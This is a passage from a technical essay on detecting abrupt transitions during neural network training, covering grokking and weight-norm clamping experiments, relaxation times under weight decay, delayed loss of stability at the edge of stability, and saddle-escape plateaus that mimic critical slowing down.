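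The same group trained a recurrent network of 100 neurons at a higher learning rate, and that network did go through a saddle-node bifurcation. Its gradient fell practically to zero, and learning stopped. In this model, then, the abrupt improvement happens without a bifurcation, and the bifurcation coincides with a failure to learn. The driver also depends on the state here, because the gradient that changes r depends on how well the activity solved the task.

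### Training time as a stand-in

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) argue carefully for using training time as a control parameter in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*. A Hopfield network stores patterns as attractors, stable states to which its activity returns from nearby starting points. Theirs had 81 neurons and 3,240 separate connection weights. They showed it six random patterns in a repeating cycle, each for 12 time units. The network learned them by a Hebbian rule, which ties the connection between two neurons to the product of their activities.

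Essex and colleagues note that the network and its weights, treated as one system with fixed settings, have no bifurcations because no parameter is changing. They therefore froze the weights at their values at training time t, removed the input and searched for equilibria of the activity alone, repeating this for many values of t. The training signal and the starting values determine the weights at every moment, so t marks positions along a single path through weight space and is a legitimate bifurcation parameter for the frozen network.

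At first the network had one equilibrium. At t = 6.5 a pitchfork bifurcation made it unstable and produced two stable ones. A pair of saddle-node bifurcations at t = 22.88 and two more pairs near t = 35.9 created further equilibria. Later the network lost memories. One pattern that had its own attractor at t = 500 had lost it by t = 2,000. Essex and colleagues trace forgetting to bifurcations as well.

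Only some of these events could give the usual kind of warning. When a saddle-node bifurcation creates an equilibrium, there was no equilibrium there beforehand, so there is no earlier recovery to measure. Recovery does slow before a pitchfork bifurcation that replaces one stable state with two nearby ones, but this isn't a critical transition by Kuehn's definition, because the activity moves away gradually. Forgetting fits the theory best, because the equilibrium that stores a memory can disappear while the activity is resting there.

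Even in this clean case, using time as the control parameter leaves out part of the mechanism. While t rises steadily, most of the weights keep oscillating as the patterns repeat. The saddle-nodes at 22.88 and 35.9 fall just before the changes of pattern at 24 and 36, so the pattern being presented probably matters. Ordinary training adds random minibatches, so runs with different seeds follow different paths and can be at different distances from a threshold at the same step.

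### Slowing down in generated text

The step at which a phenomenon appears is also easy to confuse with its control parameter. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) generated text with a 160-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. They varied the sampling temperature, which sets how often the model picks unlikely tokens, and converted the texts into sequences of parts of speech. The text was repetitive at low temperatures and incoherent at high ones. In between, near a temperature of 1, the frequency of proper nouns took longer to settle to its long-run level, which they identify as critical slowing down.

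They then repeated the analysis on earlier checkpoints. The transition was absent at steps 0 and 16 and appeared at around step 100 of 143,000. In this analysis, the state is the generated text, the control parameter is the temperature, and the recovery takes place over tokens, so critical slowing down near training step 100 is not a warning sign from the training run. The result shows that by about step 100, training has produced a model that has a transition in temperature. The experiment did not test whether the weights recovered more slowly from disturbances at that step.

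### Intervening on the weight norm

The weight norm is one of the quantities that change during training, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports an unusually direct experiment on it. The experiment trained small networks on addition modulo a prime number. When the norm was left free to change, it rose while the network memorised its training data, peaked near step 340 and then fell under weight decay. Test accuracy jumped when the norm had fallen to about 55 (for the prime 59), and that value varied by only 1–2% as the fraction of data used for training ranged from 0.30 to 0.65. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found similar norms at the jump in five networks of equal width, with a spread of 14.5%, and interprets them as a threshold below which the network can reach the general solution.

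These observations look like a control parameter reaching a critical value. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tested that reading by holding the norm fixed. Starting after memorisation but before the jump, it rescaled all the weights after every update to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. Runs with and without rescaling shared the same initial weights and data split. The experiment covered four norms and four learning rates, with 16 seeds for each combination and up to 30,000 steps per run.

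The networks grokked at every norm, including norms well above the supposed threshold, but they took longer at higher norms. At the lowest learning rate, the median time to grok rose from 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 27,925 at 1.30 times, a factor of about 19. In a finer sweep between 0.85 and 1.25 times the usual norm, the delay grew exponentially, roughly doubling with each increase of a tenth of the usual norm. The researchers report that varying the learning rate over an eightfold range changed the delay by about a factor of two. Their results at the usual norm show a factor of more than three, which is still much smaller than the effect of the norm.

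The experiment had two good controls. Holding the norm at its usual value produced essentially no delay, so the repeated rescaling did not cause the delay seen at other values. When the norm was rescaled once and then released, it drifted back, so the time to grok stayed within about 15% of the free run's. The norm therefore behaves partly like a state variable, with a level to which it returns. The strength of weight decay influences that level. The norm at grokking was about 63, 55 and 49 for weight-decay strengths of 0.3, 1 and 3.

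How the norm affects the delay is less clear, because larger weights also produce larger logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its output probabilities. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) separates the two by holding the norm fixed and dividing the logits by an adjustable constant. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, most of the norm's effect on the delay came through logit scale. Under squared error, the norm's effect was about half as large and did not come through logit scale.

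The result also has limits outside the original setting. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activity and so cancel much of the effect of larger weights. In a small attention network with such layers, holding the norm of one group of weights above its usual value changed the delay by at most about a factor of two. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay while the norm rose continuously, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

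### Setting a time scale and controlling a bifurcation

A quantity can change how fast a system moves without changing its equilibria. For example, multiplying the term −(X² + λ) in the fold equation by a positive number c leaves the equilibria in place but changes the recovery rate to 2c√|λ|. If c falls slowly from 1 to 0.1 while λ stays at −1 and the noise stays the same, the variance rises to 2.5σ² and the lag-1 autocorrelation to 0.82. The earlier table gives the same values for λ = −0.01, which is almost at the threshold, so we cannot use variance and autocorrelation to tell whether a system is near the threshold or just moving more slowly.

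The clamping experiment allows a rough check of which description suits the weight norm. Suppose the memorising state disappears in a fold when the norm falls below a critical value. A network held above that value would stay in the memorising state indefinitely, unless noise pushed it out. A network held slightly below it would pass through the ghost of that state, with a delay proportional to one over the square root of the distance to the fold. As an illustration, the last column of the table below gives a curve of this form fitted to the shortest and longest delays, which puts the fold at 1.301 times the usual norm.

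| Norm held at (multiple of the usual value) | Median steps to grok | Steps expected from a fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 1,492 (fitted) |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | about 1,800 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | about 2,600 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 27,925 (fitted) |

The fit is poor in the middle. A fold predicts modest delays until very close to the threshold and then a steep rise, whereas the measured delays grow throughout, and less steeply at the top. This doesn't exclude every bifurcation, because the square-root law only holds near a fold and other types have other laws. The researchers also leave open whether a norm far above 1.30 would prevent grokking altogether, but their data don't require a threshold in the norm.

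The escape formula also gives an exponential delay if the barrier rises in proportion to the norm. That explanation is hard to apply here, because these runs used the full training data at every step and so had no minibatch noise to push the state over a barrier.

The most natural reading is that the norm sets the speed of a process that continues while the norm is constant. If that process has a slow driver, it must be some other quantity in the network. The process may also have no slow driver, and the network may be moving gradually towards the general solution without any equilibrium to lose.

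### Holding the candidate fixed

The same kind of experiment can test other candidates. A researcher trains several copies from a checkpoint well before the jump, using the same data order for each. The candidate is left to vary in one copy and held at a different fixed value in each of the others. If the candidate controls a bifurcation, copies held short of the threshold should stay in the old state, and copies held past it should jump. If every copy jumps but the delays differ, the candidate sets a time scale. If holding it fixed makes no difference, it was probably following the transition rather than driving it.

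A copy that hasn't jumped may just need more time. In the weight-norm experiment, no network held at 1.30 times the usual norm at the lowest learning rate grokked before step 20,000, and the same researchers had earlier concluded that holding the norm there prevented grokking. With 30,000 steps, most of the networks grokked. A claim that holding a quantity prevented a transition should therefore include the run's length, preferably as a multiple of the free run's delay. Noise can cause the opposite error by making a copy jump early. Repeating each setting with many seeds helps identify noise-driven jumps, because they should be scattered in time and become rarer further from the threshold.

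The test is easier for some candidates than for others. An outside setting can be held fixed by stopping the schedule or keeping the data mixture constant. For a jump in the network's own activity, loading a checkpoint holds all the weights fixed at once. Sharpness is harder to hold fixed because this requires changing the loss function or the optimizer, and either change may affect the transition in ways unrelated to sharpness. A control like the one for the norm, which holds the candidate at the value it would have had anyway, shows how much of the effect comes from the method of holding it. Training time can't be held fixed while the optimizer runs, so for jumps in the weights it can only stand in for some other driver.

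If the test reveals a threshold, it also gives a cleaner way to check the warning statistics. The researcher can hold the candidate parameter at several distances from the threshold, wait for the state variable to stop drifting, and measure its variance and autocorrelation at each distance. The recordings can be long because the candidate parameter is fixed. If recovery is slower in the runs held closer to the threshold, the statistics can reflect a real change in the system's dynamics. Otherwise, a rising trend in the free run must have some other cause.

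## Checking that the control parameter changes slowly enough

A researcher who holds the control parameter fixed can wait for the state variable to settle. If the parameter changes freely during the run, the researcher has to check that the state variable settles much faster than the parameter changes.

To check that the control parameter changes slowly enough, we estimate how many optimizer steps it needs to reach its threshold at its present speed, then divide by the estimated relaxation time, also in steps. Ten is a reasonable minimum for this ratio, but even ten leaves little room, because each variance estimate needs data spanning several relaxation times. The ratio falls as the parameter nears its threshold, so one estimate from early in the run isn't enough.

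### Relaxation time near a minimum

Near a minimum, n steps of plain gradient descent multiply a displacement along a direction of curvature h by (1 − ηh)ⁿ. When ηh is small, this factor is close to exp(−ηhn), which gives

relaxation time ≈ 1/(ηh) steps.

At ηh = 0.01 the approximation gives 100 steps and the exact value is 99.5, but the approximation breaks down in sharp directions, where ηh is large. At ηh = 1 a single step removes the whole displacement. Above that, the steps overshoot and the displacement takes longer to decay as ηh increases, about 9.5 steps at ηh = 1.9.

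Relaxation times differ greatly between directions. With η = 0.1, for example, a direction of curvature 10 recovers in one step, one of curvature 0.1 in 100 steps, and one of curvature 0.0001 in 100,000 steps. The check should use the relaxation time of the critical direction, because an average over all directions, or the value for the sharpest one, would make the run look closer to equilibrium than it is.

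Flat directions may never reach equilibrium. Nothing pulls a displacement back when h = 0, and a slightly curved direction behaves much the same until the run has lasted about one relaxation time. Suppose several runs start from the same weights and differ only in their minibatches. After n steps, the variance between them along a direction with relaxation time τ has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−2n/τ) of its final value, which is 18% after a tenth of a relaxation time and 86% after a full one. The variance therefore grows almost fivefold between those two times, even though the curvature, the noise and the control parameter are constant.

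The formula needs changes for most optimizers used in practice. Adam, for example, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with small gradients recover sooner than expected from η alone. It is safer to measure the relaxation time with the displaced copies described earlier. If the difference between the two runs halves in 700 steps, the relaxation time is 700/ln 2, or about 1,010 steps.

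### Relaxation under weight decay

Weight decay adds a slower recovery that doesn't depend on curvature. In this section, λ stands for the strength of weight decay, as in the literature on optimizers, and not for the control parameter of the fold. AdamW is a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay, which means that it shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled gradient:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × (rescaled gradient).

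Each AdamW step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so a past update's contribution shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(ηλ) steps. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, describe the weights as a moving average of updates over that many recent steps. They also warn that the original AdamW paper defined the decay differently from the major current software libraries, so the formula applies only where the code multiplies λ by η.

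The memory of the weights equals their relaxation time only if later gradients don't depend on how far the weights have been displaced. Under plain gradient descent with decoupled decay, a displacement along a direction with curvature h shrinks by the factor 1 − η(h + λ) per step, so the relaxation time is 1/(η(h + λ)). Decay hardly affects this time where h is much larger than λ. Where the loss is flat, the relaxation time is 1/(ηλ). Weight decay therefore gives flat directions an equilibrium, but a run has to last several times 1/(ηλ) to reach it.

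The number of relaxation times in a training run depends on the learning rate η and the weight decay λ, because the relaxation time is 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0005 and λ = 1.0, which are common values in grokking experiments, the relaxation time is 2,000 steps, so a run of 40,000 steps contains 20 of them. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, it is about 33,000 steps, so a run of 100,000 steps contains three. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes a decay of 0.1 as typical for language models and recommends lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. On that schedule the average learning rate is half its peak, so the same 100,000-step run contains one and a half relaxation times.

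Training for longer may not make the control parameter change slowly enough either. Wang and Aitchison trained two image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet and a 124-million-parameter language model on subsets of a web-text collection. The best value of 1/(ηλ), measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant as the data set grew. Tuning weight decay to match this lengthens the relaxation time in proportion to the run, so the number of relaxation times per run stays the same. The evidence for language models is weaker because each setting was run with only one seed.

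The length of the whole run also matters less than the number of relaxation times before the jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* lists the step at which each run grokked. All the runs used a weight decay of 1.0. In the SCAN task, the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

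| Task | Learning rate | 1/(ηλ) in steps | Steps to grok | Multiples of 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 115,000 | 1.2 |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,500–7,200 | 0.65–0.72 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 1,800–16,000 | 0.9–8 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 29,000–44,000 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Dyck | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 5,800–10,800 | 2.9–5.4 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,900–7,500 | 2.9–7.5 |

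Nine of the twelve SCAN runs that grokked did so in less than twice 1/(ηλ), so their flat directions had barely settled before the jump. The Dyck runs took longer relative to 1/(ηλ), but those at learning rates of 0.003 or below all took less than ten times 1/(ηλ). At 0.01 they took 29 to 119 times 1/(ηλ), but their accuracy crossed the grokking threshold dozens of times, so there was no single jump to warn of. Strongly curved directions recover much sooner than 1/(ηλ), so the table doesn't rule out an equilibrium in some particular state variable, but anyone who claims such an equilibrium should measure that variable's relaxation time.

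### The time left before the threshold

The time left before the threshold is easy to calculate if the threshold is known. For the overshooting instability of plain gradient descent, the threshold is a sharpness of 2/η, so the number of steps left is the remaining distance divided by the rise in sharpness per step. For an outside setting such as the data mixture, researchers can locate the threshold by doing several runs, each with the setting held at a different value.

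When the threshold is unknown, a researcher can roughly check whether the control parameter changes slowly enough by measuring how fast the relaxation time τ grows. Near a fold with a steady driver, τ is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of steps left before the threshold. It therefore grows by τ/(2s) per step, so the ratio s/τ is one divided by twice that growth. Suppose τ is 500 steps at step 10,000 and 700 at step 14,000. It has grown by an average of 0.05 steps per step, which gives a ratio of about 10 at step 12,000, with about 6,000 steps left. For bifurcations in which the recovery rate falls in direct proportion to the distance from the threshold, τ grows by τ/s per step, and the same measurements would give a ratio of about 20. This estimate assumes that a threshold exists, so it can't be evidence for one. A falling learning rate also lengthens τ, and a researcher has to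 correct for that first.

If training itself moves the control parameter, lowering the learning rate may not slow the parameter relative to the system's recovery, because both slow down. The weight norm, for example, shrinks more slowly at a lower learning rate. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes that the delay between memorising and grokking is proportional to 1/(ηλ) times the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms before and after grokking, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. (With AdamW the norm can contract faster than ηλ.) The paper's 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a parity task fit the predicted dependence on weight decay (R² = 0.97) and learning rate (R² = 0.92).

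Suppose the weight norm must halve to reach a threshold. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, this takes 0.69/(ηλ) steps by decay alone. Under plain gradient descent, a direction of curvature h recovers in 1/(η(h + λ)) steps. The ratio of halving time to recovery time is therefore 0.69(1 + h/λ), which doesn't depend on the learning rate. A ratio of ten requires h to be at least 13 times λ, but a direction's curvature falls as it approaches instability. Weaker weight decay would help, because it slows the norm's decline without slowing the recovery that comes from curvature.

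The clamping experiment is evidence against a threshold in the norm, but the same calculation applies to any quantity that weight decay changes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* also reports that, on a task other than modular arithmetic, changing the learning rate altered the time to grok about fourfold, while the norm at grokking varied by about 3%. This is expected if the learning rate mainly sets how fast the run follows a similar path. A researcher can slow an outside schedule, however, by stretching it over more steps without changing the learning rate.

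### A controlled sweep through the stability limit

The best test of slow-driver theory in a neural network concerns the sharpness crossing the optimizer's stability limit. Once the sharpness reaches that limit, training on the full data set often continues with the sharpness near the limit and the weights oscillating. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, studied the crossing itself. The control parameter is R, the sharpness divided by the stability limit, so the minimum is stable below R = 1 and unstable above it. Itin used a form of gradient descent with momentum 0.9 whose limit is 38/η, where η is the learning rate, compared with 2/η for plain gradient descent.

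At R = 1 the minimum becomes unstable, but a run doesn't leave it at once. Let Λ(R) be the change per step in the logarithm of a small displacement. It is negative below the limit and positive above it. Momentum keeps it at −0.0527 over almost the whole stable range, which corresponds to a relaxation time of 19 steps. Above the limit it rises steeply, to 0.15 at R = 1.01 and 0.57 at R = 1.1. If R rises by ρ per step, the run spends 1/ρ steps on each unit of R, and the logarithm of the displacement changes in total by

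(1/ρ) ∫ Λ(R) dR.

Going from R = 0.5 to R = 1 at ρ = 0.003 takes 167 steps, in which a displacement shrinks by a factor of about 6,500. It has to grow by the same factor above the limit before it is back at its original size. The return happens at the value R_out for which

∫ Λ(R) dR = 0, integrated from R_in to R_out,

where R_in is the value at which the sweep began. This is the entry–exit relation of the mathematician Anatoly Neishtadt, who worked out the theory of such delays in the 1980s. For Itin's optimizer it puts the exit at 1.080 times the limit for a start at R = 0.5, and at 1.118 for a start at 0.1. A sweep that begins further below the limit has more shrinkage to undo, so it leaves later.

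The value of R at the exit does not depend on the rate ρ, because a slower sweep shrinks the displacement more but also gives it proportionally more steps to grow. The delay does get longer in steps, so an exit at R = 1.080 that comes 80 steps after the limit when ρ = 0.001 would come 800 steps after it when ρ = 0.0001. This kind of delay requires an equilibrium that still exists after it becomes unstable, so it does not occur in a fold, where the equilibrium disappears.

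Itin tested the relation on a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on 2,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The network first trained for 1,500 steps at R = 0.5, on the full data and in double precision to keep rounding errors small. Itin then reset the learning rate at every step so that R followed an almost straight ramp. In ordinary training the sharpness rises while the learning rate stays fixed, but R depends only on their product. A second copy of the network started slightly displaced along the sharpest direction and took steps of the same size, and Itin tracked the difference between the copies.

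The prediction came from a linear two-variable model that used the measured curvature and had no fitted parameters. Itin ran 84 ramps with three seeds, starting values from 0.1 to 0.97 and rates from 0.001 to 0.1 per step. Three slow ramps were excluded because the undisplaced copy had begun to oscillate on its own. In all 81 others, the displacement returned to its original size at the same step in the network as in the model. In the median run, the network and model displacements never differed by more than 0.041% of the current displacement. The largest difference was 2% at rates of 0.003 and above, and 25% at the slowest rate. Repeating one slow ramp with a smaller initial displacement and more frequent curvature estimates reduced that difference to 1.9%.

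The exits also agreed with Neishtadt's simpler relation. At a rate of 0.003, starting at 0.1 led to an exit at 1.115, compared with 1.118 from the relation. Starting at 0.9 led to an exit at 1.020, compared with 1.029. For starts up to 0.9, the discrepancy was at most 0.010 at this rate and at most 0.004 at a rate of 0.001. A smaller discrepancy at the slower rate is expected because the relation is a formula for the slow limit.

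### Noise and the memory of the start

The delay depends on the starting point only because the displacement can become extremely small. Noise stops it from shrinking below a certain level. Once the displacement reaches that level, its size no longer depends on where the sweep began, and growth above the limit starts from the noise.

Itin showed this by adding random errors to the gradients of the second copy. With a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ per weight, the exit still depended on the start and ranged from 1.090 to 1.020. With 10⁻⁷, the exit was between 1.05 and 1.06 for every start up to 0.5. With 10⁻⁵, the displacement returned to its original size as soon as R passed the limit. For each setting, the linear model gave a range of exits from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and 42 of 45 network exits fell inside it. That is more than the expected 36, partly because the count includes the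 noisiest runs, where the network and the model both left on the first step past the limit. Minibatch noise is usually far larger than any of these values, so the exit is unlikely to depend on the start in ordinary training.

*Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping* (Cantisán, Yanchuk and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in simulations of three standard models, which describe convection, a nerve cell and chemical chaos. With fast drivers, the delay depended on the starting value, but with slow drivers the state came so close to its equilibrium that rounding errors determined the delay instead. The delay, measured as how far the control parameter overshoots the threshold, then shrank as the square root of the driver's speed. A driver four times slower therefore overshoots by half as much but takes twice as long to do it.

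Ordinary training can cross the limit much faster than Itin's slow ramps. Itin also recorded 15 runs of ResNet-32, an image classifier, some of them with modified optimizers. Nine crossed at 0.04 per step or faster, and their effective sharpness peaked at 2.0 to 3.6 times the limit. The six slower runs stayed below 1.2 times the limit. A smaller network with plain momentum crossed at about 0.010 per step or less and overshot the limit by at most 6%. Faster crossings went with larger overshoots, as the theory predicts. But most of the ResNet overshoots were larger than the model allows, and Itin has not found what sets their size.

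If R rises by 0.04 per step, it goes from 0.5 to 1 in 12.5 steps, which is 0.7 times the relaxation time of 19 steps. At 0.010 per step, the ratio is 2.6. At 0.001, the slowest controlled ramp, the ratio is 26 at R = 0.5 but falls below ten once R passes 0.81. So a close match between theory and experiment in a controlled sweep doesn't show that the sharpness is a slow driver in an ordinary run. In addition, Itin tested the delay only near a well-trained state, where the sharpest direction is almost perfectly linear.

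### How a faster driver shortens the warning

*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) measures how much a faster driver shortens the warning time. No comparable experiment measures this for neural network training. The experiment used a Rijke tube, a metre-long duct with an electrically heated wire mesh inside. Above a certain heating power, the air in the tube starts to oscillate loudly. When the experimenters changed the power in steps and let the system settle each time, the oscillations appeared at about 600 watts, through a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. They then raised the voltage steadily at different rates and recorded the pressure 10,000 times per second.

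Faster ramps delayed the jump. At 120 millivolts per second, the oscillations set in about 470 watts beyond the threshold. In the fastest ramps, they began only after the power had levelled off at its maximum. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024, *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*) located the jump in recordings from a thermoacoustic system at 1.72, 1.76 and 1.87 volts for ramps of 20, 40 and 60 millivolts per second. They point out that the usual methods for predicting a tipping point ignore this delay.

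Pavithran and Sujith measured warning time from when the lag-1 autocorrelation exceeded 0.4 to the onset of oscillations. This time scaled as the ramp rate to the power −0.76 ± 0.10, so doubling the rate cut it by about 40%, and a tenfold increase cut it to roughly a sixth. The exponent stayed the same for autocorrelation thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8. Variance was a much less useful warning because it rose steeply only at about the onset.

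Fast ramps left less time to react between the alarm and the jump. Because the alarm came at a heating power far below that of the jump, a plot against power would make these ramps look easier to predict. The measured warning time runs until the visible onset, not the 600-watt threshold, so it includes the delay after the quiet state loses stability. Cantisán and colleagues note that reversing the driver during this delay can still prevent the jump.

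The exponent shouldn't be applied to training. A simulated version of the tube also gave a power law, but with different exponents. The rise in autocorrelation was also partly due to a faint regular oscillation emerging from uncorrelated background noise, and a loss curve may have no equivalent. Lead times for training should still be given in steps, together with the speed of the driver.

### What to report and what a failed check implies

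Anyone who claims that a run has a slow driver should report the relaxation time in steps, how it was measured, and the state variable and direction it refers to. They should also report the path of the control parameter, the threshold, and the evidence for that threshold. If the only evidence is the jump, the threshold probably lies somewhat earlier, and the time left before reaching it is shorter than it looks. They should include the learning-rate schedule, weight decay and minibatch size too, because these change the relaxation time or the noise.

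The ratio should be given at several points along the run, including the last stretch of data before the alarm, because a single figure for the whole run would hide any decline. In the example with relaxation times of 500 and 700 steps, if the transition is a fold, about 8,000 steps remain before it at the first measurement and 4,000 at the second. The ratio falls from 16 to under 6, so only the early variance estimates pass the check.

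A run that fails this check may still have a threshold and may still jump, but its variance and autocorrelation no longer describe the system's stability at the current value of the control parameter, because the state is still responding to earlier values. Flat variance or autocorrelation therefore doesn't show that the run is safe, and a rise may reflect a state that hasn't settled. Climate researchers have the same difficulty with oceans and ice caps, which respond slowly while the climate now changes fast. According to *No warning for slow transitions*, their recovery rates will probably be hard to assess from modern records. A fast driver also makes rate-induced tipping possible.

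A researcher can restart a training run from a checkpoint under different conditions. If an outside schedule sets the driver, the researcher can stretch the schedule until the driver changes slowly enough relative to the network's recovery. If training itself moves the driver, holding the driver fixed at several values is usually better than lowering the learning rate. If neither is possible, the researcher can still displace copies of the network at successive checkpoints and compare how fast they recover, which measures recovery directly instead of inferring it from fluctuations. This only works while the copies recover faster than the driver moves. If the relaxation time is longer than the time left before the jump, no measurement within the run can show the recovery in time.

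## Plateaus in training that are not equilibria

A relaxation time exists only if the network has an equilibrium to return to. A flat loss curve shows only that the loss is changing slowly, which happens in gradient descent wherever the gradient is small, so it doesn't establish that an equilibrium exists. The network may be slow to leave a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. It may also be drifting along a set of weights that all fit the data equally well, or learning at a low rate. Test accuracy can jump at the end of any of these plateaus even though no stable equilibrium has weakened.

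### Slow escape from a saddle

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the simplest case. Their network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so its output is the input multiplied by two weight matrices. For suitable inputs and starting weights, training splits into independent problems, one for each correlation between inputs and outputs. In one such problem, s is the strength of the correlation in the data, a is the strength of the connection into the hidden layer, and b is the strength of the connection out of it. The network has learned the correlation when ab = s. Gradient descent on the error ½(s − ab)² gives

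τa′ = b(s − ab)

τb′ = a(s − ab),

where τ is one over the learning rate, in steps. Both right-hand sides are zero at a = b = 0, so a network that started with all its weights at zero would never learn. Any small start with a = b grows, however, because each connection strengthens the other. The product u = ab then follows

τu′ = 2u(s − u),

and the time it takes to go from u₀ to u₁ is

(τ/2s) × ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

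With s = 1, the network reaches half strength after 3.5τ if it starts from u = 0.001, and after 6.9τ if it starts from u = 0.000001. The smaller start doubles the plateau, but the rise keeps the same shape and takes 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% in both cases. The data, learning rate and loss function stay the same throughout both runs, so no control parameter has changed. No equilibrium has lost stability either, because the point the network lingers near was unstable from the start.

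The curvature of the error confirms this. Along the direction in which a and b grow together, the curvature is 3u − s, which is −1 at the saddle. When u reaches 0.01, the error is still 98% of its initial value and the curvature is −0.97. Before a fold, by contrast, the curvature in the critical direction is positive and falls towards zero.

When the data contain several correlations, the network learns the stronger ones first, so the loss falls in steps although nothing outside the network changes. A correlation of s = 0.25 takes 11τ to reach half strength from u = 0.001. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also approximated the learning curves of a nonlinear network on the same task, but they expect the match to depend on the problem.

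### Variance and autocorrelation near a saddle

Suppose gradient noise acts on the network while it is close to the saddle. Let c be its displacement in the growing direction. With s = 1 and time measured in units of τ, c follows dc = c dt + σdW. Across a seed ensemble in which all runs start from the same weights and differ only in data order, the variance of c after time t is

(σ²/2)(e²ᵗ − 1).

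Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, give an equivalent formula. They don't treat autocorrelation, but it follows from the same equation. The correlation across the ensemble between c at time t and c a time Δ later is

√[(1 − e^(−2t)) / (1 − e^(−2(t+Δ)))].

The illustrative values below use Δ = 0.1.

| Time since the start | Variance | Correlation with the next measurement |
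|---|---|---|
| 0.1τ | 0.11σ² | 0.74 |
| 0.5τ | 0.86σ² | 0.95 |
| 1τ | 3.2σ² | 0.986 |
| 2τ | 27σ² | 0.998 |

Both statistics rise together, as they do before a fold, and a jump follows. Anyone who scored only whether the alarm preceded the jump would count this as a success. But the alarm isn't evidence of critical slowing down, because in this direction the network never had a recovery rate that could decline.

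A researcher with a single run could estimate the factor that links each displacement to the next. Near this saddle the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105, throughout the plateau, whereas at a stable equilibrium it would be below 1. The difference is hard to see if measurements are close together. With τ = 2,000 steps and a measurement at every step, the factor is 1.0005, and the researcher can't distinguish that from 0.9995 with a short record.

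### Abrupt shifts under constant conditions

In ecology, a long transient is a state that lasts a long time and then ends even though conditions haven't changed. Sadhu and Chakraborty Thakur (2022), in *Analysis of long transients and detection of early warning signals of extinction*, list several known causes. One is the ghost of a vanished equilibrium, which also explained the pause in the recurrent-network model. Others are noise, time delays, slow passage by a saddle (a "saddle crawl-by"), and slow movement in systems with separate time scales. They note that ecologists increasingly think such transients can explain some of the abrupt shifts usually attributed to bifurcations.

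Sadhu and Chakraborty Thakur model two predator species competing for one prey, with every parameter held constant. The state in which all three coexist attracts the populations in two directions and repels them in a third. Populations that start nearby oscillate around it for a long time, then either settle into a small cycle in which all three species survive or move to a state without the weaker predator. The early oscillations look much the same in both cases. Sadhu and Chakraborty Thakur derive a combination of the populations to monitor and a critical level below which extinction must follow. This gives a warning well in advance without any critical slowing down, but it requires knowing the equations.

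Kuehn and colleagues propose a warning that requires less knowledge. A system's movements shrink exponentially as it approaches a saddle and grow exponentially as it leaves, so the logarithm of the distance between its present and earlier states falls and later rises roughly linearly. They tested this on measles counts reported every two weeks in 60 British cities from 1944 to 1966. They raised an alarm when the slope over a recent window exceeded a threshold, and counted it as correct if cases reached a tenth of the city's largest outbreak within the next five reports. The alarms did better than chance, though Kuehn and colleagues describe the results as far from ideal.

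This warning can't come long before the departure, because a random disturbance sets the departure off. An earlier warning is possible for a network that starts near a saddle, since it is already leaving at the first step. In the linear network that starts at u = 0.000001, the logarithm of u rises steadily for 4.6τ before the loss has fallen by 2%. Measuring u, or something that follows it, therefore gives a long lead time during which the loss barely changes. In a simulated epidemic, Kuehn and colleagues similarly found that contacts between infected and healthy people gave an earlier signal than the number of infected people.

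They also caution that the same transition can look like a bifurcation in one model and an escape from a saddle in another that uses different variables. In training, this could happen if one researcher treats the first layer's weights as a slow control parameter for the second layer, and another treats both layers as the state. Anyone making a claim about the mechanism should therefore state which variables it applies to.

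### Drift along equally good solutions

A network with more weights than it needs can usually fit its training data in many ways. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The model is trained on a single example, with inputs 1, 1 and 1 and answer 3, so any weights that sum to 3 fit perfectly. With weight decay, the weights first move to this plane of solutions and then along it towards the smallest solution, (1, 1, 1), where the model adds any three numbers correctly.

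For example, suppose the weights start at (5, −1, 2), the loss is half the squared error, and the weight decay λ is 0.001. Within a few time units, the model reaches about (4, −2, 1), where its training error is almost zero. But for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 3 instead of their sum, 6. Weight decay shrinks this error smoothly, as 3e^(−λt). If the test accepts any output within 0.5 of the correct sum, however, accuracy on this question jumps from zero to one at about t = 1,790.

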